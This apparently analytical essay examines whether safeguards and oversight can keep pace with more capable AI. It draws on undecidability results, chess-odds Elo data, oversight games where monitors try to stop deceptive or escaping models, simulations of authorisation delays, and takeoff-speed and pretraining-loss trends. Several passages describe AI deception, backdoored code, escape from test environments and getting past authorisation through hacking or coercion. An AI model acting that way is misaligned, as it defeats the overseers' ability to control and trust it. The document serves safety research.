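HaltHarm is hard to screen because the computation inside it might never end. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore proposed building AI that always stops, using components that developers have already proved safe. They developed the idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). A simple neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, a checker can in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and examine every output.

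This quickly becomes impractical. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, but even that is optimistic. Ten characters of ordinary text are 80 bits, and trying every ten-character message at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. They prefer to add a second program that judges each output and replaces it with a harmless one if it fails. Every output is then certain to pass, but someone still has to write a judging program that recognises harm.

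AI agents bring the original problem back because they call a model repeatedly with no fixed end. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that stops the system after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned. An AI can also do a lot of damage before it reaches the step limit.

Pérez-Acle worked out how much a time limit helps. If every program has to stop within T steps, a checker can get the right answer by simulating the program for T steps. But any checker that is always right must take close to T steps on some programs, because someone can use Turing's trick to write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% performed a forbidden operation.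 An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones at the longest program length, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But seven checkers that took shortcuts all failed, at every time limit, against programs written to defeat them.

Intelligence could therefore matter, since a capable AI might write such programs on purpose. But this would not help it against a cautious checker, which rejects any program it cannot prove harmless. If the checker's rules are sound and free of bugs, no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof that a harmful program is harmless. This is an exception to the objection's third premise, but a narrow one, because it covers only harms that somebody has defined and only code that goes through the checker.

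Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that halting systems do not solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can verify any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But an AI that rewrites itself becomes a different program, and no algorithm can determine in advance, for every such AI, whether its next change will keep it safe. On this view, only an AI that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Gumbau Mezquita points out that this result is Rice's theorem applied to changes instead of programs, so it too rules out only a method that works in every case. Developers could still prove that a particular change is safe and refuse any change that comes without a proof. That would slow self-improvement, and competitors might go ahead without such proofs.

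### The theorem at weaker stages

The proof gives the objection less support than its title suggests. It shows that no automatic test can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless, so having extra time during the weaker stages would not help people develop one before superintelligence arrives. But the proof does not depend on how intelligent an AI is, so it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would defeat a safeguard that an early-stage AGI could not.

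The theorem also applies to weaker stages. An early-stage AGI can run arbitrary programs, as can the coding agents developers use today, so a perfect Harm is as impossible for them as for a superintelligence. This poses no special problem for safeguards at those stages. Engineers have worked under the same limit since the first computers and have still verified many of the programs they cared about most.

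A program's size affects how hard it is to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with the busy beaver problem, which asks which of the simple machines with a given number of internal states prints the most symbols before it stops. No single method answers this for every number of states, but people can settle particular cases, using more complex methods as the number grows. The five-state case was still open when the paper came out, and an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Similarly, a smaller and simpler AI is probably easier to verify, which gives people some reason to try at the weaker stages.

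Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and warn that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This matters for the reply from weaker stages, which requires people to tell what stage an AI has reached. Here too, the theorem rules out only a test that works on every possible program, while developers need one that works on the systems they have built.

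## Chess at odds, oversight games and a simulation: how far greater skill goes

The halting theorem does not settle the objection's third premise, that a much smarter AI can find a way around any safeguard. Contests between unequal players are more informative. Researchers can give the weaker side an advantage, count how often it wins, and see how much extra skill the stronger side needs to overcome that advantage. They have done this with chess engines and language models, and one researcher has simulated something similar.

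### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The expected score of one player against another is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, 10^(400/400) is 10 and E is 1/11, so the weaker player can expect about 9% of the points. Every further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

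| Opponent's lead in rating | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, so ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a FIDE Master has reached 2300, a typical International Master is at about 2400, and the best grandmasters are above 2700. A strong player's rating tends to be higher on the free chess site Lichess than on the FIDE scale.

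### A chess engine that starts without some of its pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine far stronger than any human. Volunteers have built versions that give odds, meaning they start with pieces missing, and anyone can play them on Lichess. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, collected games from a version that offers 14 handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks, and sorted the results by the human's rating and time limit. In Gillen's own games, the engine overcame its disadvantage more often than not.

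Gillen suspected that these records overstate the engine's strength. People who keep winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves fast, and its opponents may copy its pace and play worse than usual. Gillen's estimates of the human rating needed to break even at each handicap seemed too high by perhaps a couple of hundred points.

Organised events give more reliable numbers. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on home computers, described one in which 19 strong players competed for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, a score of 71%. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points. The opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela without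 a rook was playing at about 2321. Many of the opponents were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their ability, and Kaufman estimated that a player would really need a rating of about 2400 to break even.

The table gives the best available estimates of how strong a human has to be to score 50%. The figures for a missing queen come from a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and describe the bot at that time. Later versions are stronger.

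| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Human level needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2600 FIDE |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2400 FIDE |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2000 FIDE (a guess from five games) |
| A queen | 5 minutes, or 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2350 FIDE |
| A queen | 1 minute + 1 second a move | about 2550 FIDE |
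| A queen | 1 minute | the level of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best speed players |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE rating in fast chess is above 2700, won 20 to 14.

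The human's thinking time matters as much as the missing pieces. With three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela without a rook beat grandmasters from the world's top 50 by 39 wins to 9, with 11 draws. That gave it a performance rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games. If the Elo formula holds for odds games, a player who breaks even with Leela in fast chess would score about 97% against it in slow chess. Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so nearly all the benefit of a slower game goes to the human. Overseers who can make an AI wait for approval have a similar advantage.

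Which pieces are missing also matters. A commenter on Gillen's post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter expected to lose if Leela were missing its queen and a knight instead. The two handicaps are of similar size, 13 and 12 points by the values in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). But an engine left with a queen and two rooks soon has few possible moves, and after an exchange or two a beginner can check them all. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that containment works better when it leaves an AI with few options than when it removes something valuable but leaves many options.

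### Why chess may mislead in either direction

Chess could make superior skill look less powerful than it is. Both players can see the whole board, the rules don't change, and Leela's opponents know it is trying to win. Leela cannot make a kind of move its opponent has never heard of or persuade the arbiter to ignore cheating. An AI at work in the real world has far more options, and its overseers see only part of what it does and may not even know that they are in a contest.

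Other features of chess help the engine. Its opponents play alone and cannot take a move back, consult anyone or stop the game, while overseers can bring in colleagues and other AI systems and switch the machine off. Leela has also had a lot of practice. Leela Chess Zero reported that ordinary versions of the engine played much worse as more pieces were removed. The bots became strong only after special training, which, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, took 100,000 to 500,000 games per network, typically against a human-like network. An AI facing a safeguard for the first time might have had no such practice, and if it were caught, it might not get another attempt.

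A handicap that only lets a human break even is also much too small to serve as a safeguard. By the Elo formula, to score 99%, a human must be rated about 800 points above the break-even level. In slow chess, they would need a rating of about 3400 against Leela without a knight and about 3200 against Leela without a rook, and no human has come near either. Against Leela without two knights they would need about 2800, which only a few players in the world have reached. The formula fits odds games only roughly, since Leela performed better in Jerusalem against the stronger opponents, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

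Gillen thought the games would be most useful to people who believe that structural advantages usually beat intelligence. They are less useful in arguments among safety researchers, who, according to Gillen, mostly agree about how likely a near-human AI would be to escape.

### Weak models guarding strong ones

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues applied Elo ratings to oversight. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to maintain oversight and a Houdini tries to defeat it. Nearly every model played both roles against nearly every other, and each received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

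The researchers expected general ability to help only within a certain range. A model too weak to understand a game gains nothing from being slightly stronger, and a model that already plays perfectly cannot improve. They confirmed this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A child who knows this and goes first will beat any superintelligence, so in at least some contests the third premise is false however large the capability gap.

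The oversight games were less one-sided. The table shows Engels and colleagues' estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side after reading two models argue | 51.7% |
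| Backdoor Code | An auditor says whether a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks best, but it is almost worthless because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. According to the researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls quickly towards zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

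These figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The general ratings of the models in the experiments ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The Houdinis were also following instructions to play an adversary, and in Wargames another language model decided who had won.

The slopes of those lines may be more useful than the percentages. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, although Guards started well ahead. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. If developers upgrade their overseers as fast as the systems they oversee, the first three contests should become easier for the overseers and the code contest harder.

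### Climbing in small steps

Engels and colleagues also asked whether a chain of overseers could do better than a single one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. It is a simple model of handing alignment from one generation of AI to the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. If general ability is worth the same to both sides, their formula comes to

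p = [1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

where g is the total gap, n is the number of equal steps, and a is the Guard's head start, meaning its lead in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Guard's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
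| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Small steps help only if the game favours the overseer (the Guard). Without a head start, the Guard is more likely to lose than win each step, and a longer chain gives it more chances to lose. With a large head start, each small step is fairly safe, and the chain can reach a system the first Guard could never have overseen alone. Engels and colleagues found that, in general, a single step is best when the game favours the Houdini.

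The gains depend on the steps being independent and on every successful step producing an overseer that people can trust. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that errors could compound along a chain. If one link is untrustworthy and nobody notices, it will check the next. Even the best result in the table leaves a 12% chance of failure, while American regulators expect fewer than one fatality for every 100,000 hours of flight. Developers might also have to repeat the process. If each chain fails 12% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control drops below half after six chains.

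### Results from 2026

The decline with capability has appeared again in later work. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether AI judges could spot deception in the records of AI agents, and found that the judges became less accurate as the agents got larger. In its proposed method, which did much better, a language model only picks out simple facts from the record, and a conventional logic solver works out what follows from them. Accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent, even when a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was checking an agent with 72 billion. Like the cautious checker for the medical pump, this method makes extra intelligence less of an advantage. However, the test covered six types of deception, and a more capable agent might find other types.

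Work on debate suggests that the skill gap also affects which oversight method works best. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weaker judge give more accurate rewards to a stronger model in training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. These results come from a single pair of advisers.

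All the Guards in Engels and colleagues' games were language models, which may be poor stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used the same AI debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy before the debate. The debates led the human judges, but not the weaker AI judges, to correct themselves. Human overseers may therefore do somewhat better than the 2025 estimates imply, at least in debate.

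### Luuk's ceiling on the value of intelligence

Luuk (2026), of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, considers research speed in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk argues that superintelligence would not be decisive by itself, because discoveries need tests and actions need permission. Luuk defines one system as more intelligent than another if its proposed hypotheses pass their tests more often when both have the same knowledge and computing budget.

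The simulation reduces intelligence to a single number, β, the chance that an agent picks the best hypothesis available. The rest of the time it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

π = β + (1 − β)r

and the speed-up from greater intelligence is one agent's π divided by the other's. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If 5% of hypotheses are productive, the speed-up is 0.905 / 0.145, or about 6.2. If they are all productive, it is 1, since picking at random works just as well. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the speed-up approaches 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and it can never go higher.

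Luuk then had agents search for up to 100 real discoveries hidden among 900 useless ideas. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In some runs, ten important steps also needed authorisation, which made them 20 times slower in the digital scenario and 5 times slower in the physical one.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
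|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisation delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no authorisation delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisation delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, they made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower. This is mostly because the superintelligent agent's original time was much shorter. The delays added 41 units to its time and 56 to the ordinary agent's. Even with all the delays, the superintelligent agent finished in 51.5 units, while the ordinary agent needed 90.3 without any.

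The ceiling of 9 is also an input to the model, because it follows from giving the ordinary agent a β of 0.1. When Luuk ran the simulation with a weaker agent, whose β of 0.009 raises the ceiling to 100, the digital speed-up was 54.5 without delays and 14.2 with them. Nobody knows what β to assign to human researchers, so we cannot use the simulation to work out how far ahead of them a superintelligence would be.

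### Two assumptions behind the simulation

Luuk assumes that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, and calls this the model's "strongest structural commitment". The assumption is plausible for a clinical trial, which has to wait for patients to get better or worse, but less so where a cleverer researcher could invent a faster test. Luuk replies that validating the new test would also take time, which is true, but the researcher would have to validate it only once.

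A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the physical scenario without delays, the superintelligent agent takes 979 units, equivalent to about ten tests. If it first spent 200 units developing an instrument that made every later test ten times faster, it would need only about 98 more, or 298 in all. Its speed-up over the ordinary agent would rise from 8.9 to about 29, far above the supposed ceiling. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out this possibility.

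The other assumption, that agents cannot avoid authorisation however intelligent they are, matters more for the objection. Luuk counts hacking or coercion as a gain in control, which the model treats separately from intelligence. This keeps the definitions tidy, but the simulation therefore assumes that the third premise is false and cannot be evidence against it.

Suppose instead that the superintelligent agent could avoid nine-tenths of the waiting in the digital scenario and the ordinary agent none of it. The superintelligent agent would finish in about 14.6 units and the ordinary one in 146, a speed-up of 10, compared with 8.6 when there were no delays. A barrier that only the more intelligent side can get past increases that side's lead. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, so getting past a barrier doesn't require superintelligence.

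Luuk accepts that controls would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that gave access to its most important functions and a superintelligence could always find it. But the superintelligence would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before people responded. Luuk argues that whether it could do this depends on how people have built the particular system. In Yudkowsky's game, for example, there is only one gatekeeper, so the AI has to win over only one person. Requiring approval from several people through separate channels would stop an AI that had won over only one of them.

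The simulation gives some support to keeping AI at weaker stages, although Luuk argues for other priorities. In both the digital and the physical scenario, an ordinary agent with no authorisation delays took longer than a superintelligent agent with every authorisation delay. Luuk accepts that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but argues that in a fast takeoff no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough, and that in a slow one the other controls would work too. This is an argument against reducing an AI's intelligence after takeoff, and it has less force against a decision not to build the more capable system yet.

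### How much of a gap a safeguard can withstand

The third premise is probably true of most safeguards when the AI is far enough ahead of its overseers, but false of many when the gap is small. For example, by the Elo formula, a safeguard that gives overseers an 800-point head start would hold 99% of the time against an AI of their own general ability, 91% of the time if the AI is 400 points ahead, 50% at 800 points and 9% at 1,200. The same safeguard would therefore be excellent against early-stage AGI and useless against a superintelligence.

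People have some influence over the head start, since they can slow the contest down, leave the AI fewer options or give it work that a simple program can check. Vinge's point about competition applies to all three. A thorough enough restriction can make the contest more like the counting game, where extra intelligence stops helping, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI that does open-ended work.

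Nobody has a reliable way to convert real safeguards into Elo points either, so the 800-point example shows only the general pattern. On the steepest part of the curve, a 400-point gain in capability turns a safeguard that usually holds into one that fails half the time. Overseers who wait for a safeguard to start failing before they replace it may therefore have very little time, depending on how fast the AI is improving.

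## OpenAI's training-loss record and how long the weaker stages may last

The reply from weaker early stages works only if those stages exist and last long enough for people to use them. For years people argued about this with almost no data from inside an AI company. OpenAI published some in November 2026. The data show a sharp speed-up in one measure of progress, and researchers disagree about what caused it.

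### Older views of how fast takeoff would be

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom treated the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement increases optimization power. Progress then speeds up unless further improvements get harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely for this reason.

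Yudkowsky had taken a similar view in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected an AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or less. His main reason was recursive self-improvement, but he also argued from evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet humans can do vastly more. That suggested to him that intelligence doesn't face steeply diminishing returns near the human level.

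Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, disagreed in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that people will probably build and widely use an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. He answered the argument from evolution by noting that evolution was not selecting our ancestors for their ability to do science. Developers are already trying to make AI useful, so they are less likely to stumble on a huge gain nobody had looked for.

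Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has lately grown by about 3%. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be faster than anything in economic history. The definition is also of little use to overseers, because factories and power stations take years to build and the capability gap could become very wide before it showed up in output.

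### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, turned much of this disagreement into a question about one number. Their work from 2025 models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and keep improving the algorithms while the supply of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate the number, which these models call r:

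r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If it doubles, the same chips can do about twice as much AI research per day. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next doubling takes more work than the last. When r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, and a research force that is twice as productive finishes it in the same time as before. When r is above 1, the extra productivity outweighs the extra difficulty, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress tapers off.

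Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes k times as long as the one before. The total time for all of them is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

provided k is less than 1. If k is 0.8, every further doubling fits within five years. If k is 0.5, they all fit within two. In a simple version of the model, k equals 2^(1/r − 1), which gives the values of r in the table.

| Each doubling takes | Value of r | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
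|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times as long as the last | 0.7 | 55 years | no limit |
| as long as the last | 1 | 10 years | no limit |
| 0.9 times as long | 1.2 | 6.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 times as long | 1.5 | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 times as long | infinite (no diminishing returns) | 2 years | 2 years |

Efficiency cannot really double forever, because every computation needs some minimum of hardware and energy. The model describes what happens before that limit.

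Everything in the last two columns also scales with the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes a month and k is 0.8, the whole process takes five months. To finish within four weeks, the first doubling would have to take less than six days. A takeoff as fast as Yudkowsky's therefore needs a very short first doubling as well as an r above 1.

Even in an explosion, the early doublings take the most time. With a first doubling of one year and a k of 0.8, efficiency rises 16-fold in the first three years and another 64-fold in the next year and a half. This is fairly good news for the weaker-stages reply, because the weaker stages take up most of the takeoff. But if people start work on safeguards a year late, far more will have changed in that year than in the year before.

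Davidson and a colleague estimated in 2025 that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. At those rates, people would probably have months to use a safeguard on early-stage AGI. That is much more than Bostrom's hours or days, but much less than most safety research has taken so far.

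### Limited computing power

The usual objection to these estimates is that AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for their own thinking. If the hardware stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers have to share the same chips, and most of them will be waiting. Luuk's simulation assumed something similar, that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power many experiments need, and better researchers would waste fewer experiments, so the shortage need not stop progress altogether. Forecasters disagree about how much it would slow progress, and this is one of their main disagreements.

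A newer version of the objection concerns the estimate of r. Many algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at a small scale and by a factor of 4 at a scale 100,000 times larger. Companies have been increasing their computing power every year, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from using them on more chips. That part of the gain would disappear in an intelligence explosion with fixed hardware.

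Davidson shows how a company could correct for this. Suppose it trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. The company should instead work out how well the 2026 algorithms do with 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

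Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, since companies probably measure progress every few months and their hardware doesn't grow much in between. That may be right, but a small correction matters if r is close to 1. With the invented figures above, an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, so the model would predict a fizzle instead of an explosion. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle this.

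### How pretraining loss works

What OpenAI did publish was its pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how testers score the result. They give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, which was "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

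log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, their scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is the average, 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of zero.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is what to track, and perhaps to limit by agreement. The table gives some of the scores, as summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the typical probability (the geometric mean) each implies for the correct token.

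| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

The differences in loss look tiny beside the differences in what the models can do. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, and a model probably needs real understanding for only a few of them. Nobody has a formula for converting a loss into a list of abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

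### The break in early 2026

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the scores of the 13 models in OpenAI's record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

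Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. If abilities at 0.70 are as different as OpenAI expects, the speed-up could shorten the time available for using a weaker system's safeguards by years.

However, the older rate of 0.022 a year is not much of a trend. It amounts to a drop of less than 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. So OpenAI's pretraining improved in one large step, barely changed for years, and then improved quickly. Dividing the new rate by an average of the large step and the flat period gives a large ratio, but that ratio doesn't show whether the new rate or the flat period was unusual.

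The measurements could also be misleading. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. He also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o. Suppose a model has a total loss of 90 on a text of 100 tokens, an average of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the text into 90 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 1.00 even though the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for such a change, it could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later speed-up look larger than it was.

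### AI-driven research or a backlog

If the break is real, it may be because AI has begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI's researchers used coding agents more and more during 2026, and the kind of feedback loop that Forethought has modeled would bend the curve in this way. If this is the cause, the weaker stages might be shorter than past progress suggests.

A duller explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its scaling problem, the company could apply everything its researchers had learned and use the extra computing power it had built up. gw estimates that five or six months passed between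 that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was enough time for a further scale-up. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

The timing favours gw. A model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025, when agents were much less capable, and OpenAI did not say it had an automated "research intern" until September 2026. GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, also scored about the same as 2026's GPT-5.5, so some of the fall after February was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model. Pachocki himself says the avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining may come "as soon as 2027". AI may well have contributed more to the models released since the summer.

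The two explanations predict different curves for 2027. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog of delayed improvements, the curve should flatten again once they run out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the curve should stay steep or get steeper.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. Anthropic's researchers also had AI agents, so if agents were the main cause of the break, one might expect the two curves to bend by more similar amounts. However, the companies use different test data, and METR warns against comparing the curves directly.

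### Why other measures show no such break

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at tasks, to teach it skills such as reasoning at length before it answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) scaled a similar index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 150.

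The Epoch Capabilities Index and the METR Capability Index each combine results from many tests. Neither index's trend changed when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. That is odd, since a model that predicts text better should do better on tests. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December 5 research note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in either ability raises the scores. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning up to 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, the scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and such notes get less review than its reports.

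Earlier results fit the hypothesis quite well. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Most of that happened while OpenAI's loss was flat. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding tasks, showed no speed-up. Models got only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have prepared them for those conditions. That measure also had only about a year of earlier data, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.

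The history of the capability measures also gives some reason to doubt that AI agents caused the recent speed-ups. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each show a single, roughly twofold acceleration on the Epoch index, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credits agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, nostalgebraist suggests, the same method, adopted later, may have caused Anthropic's.

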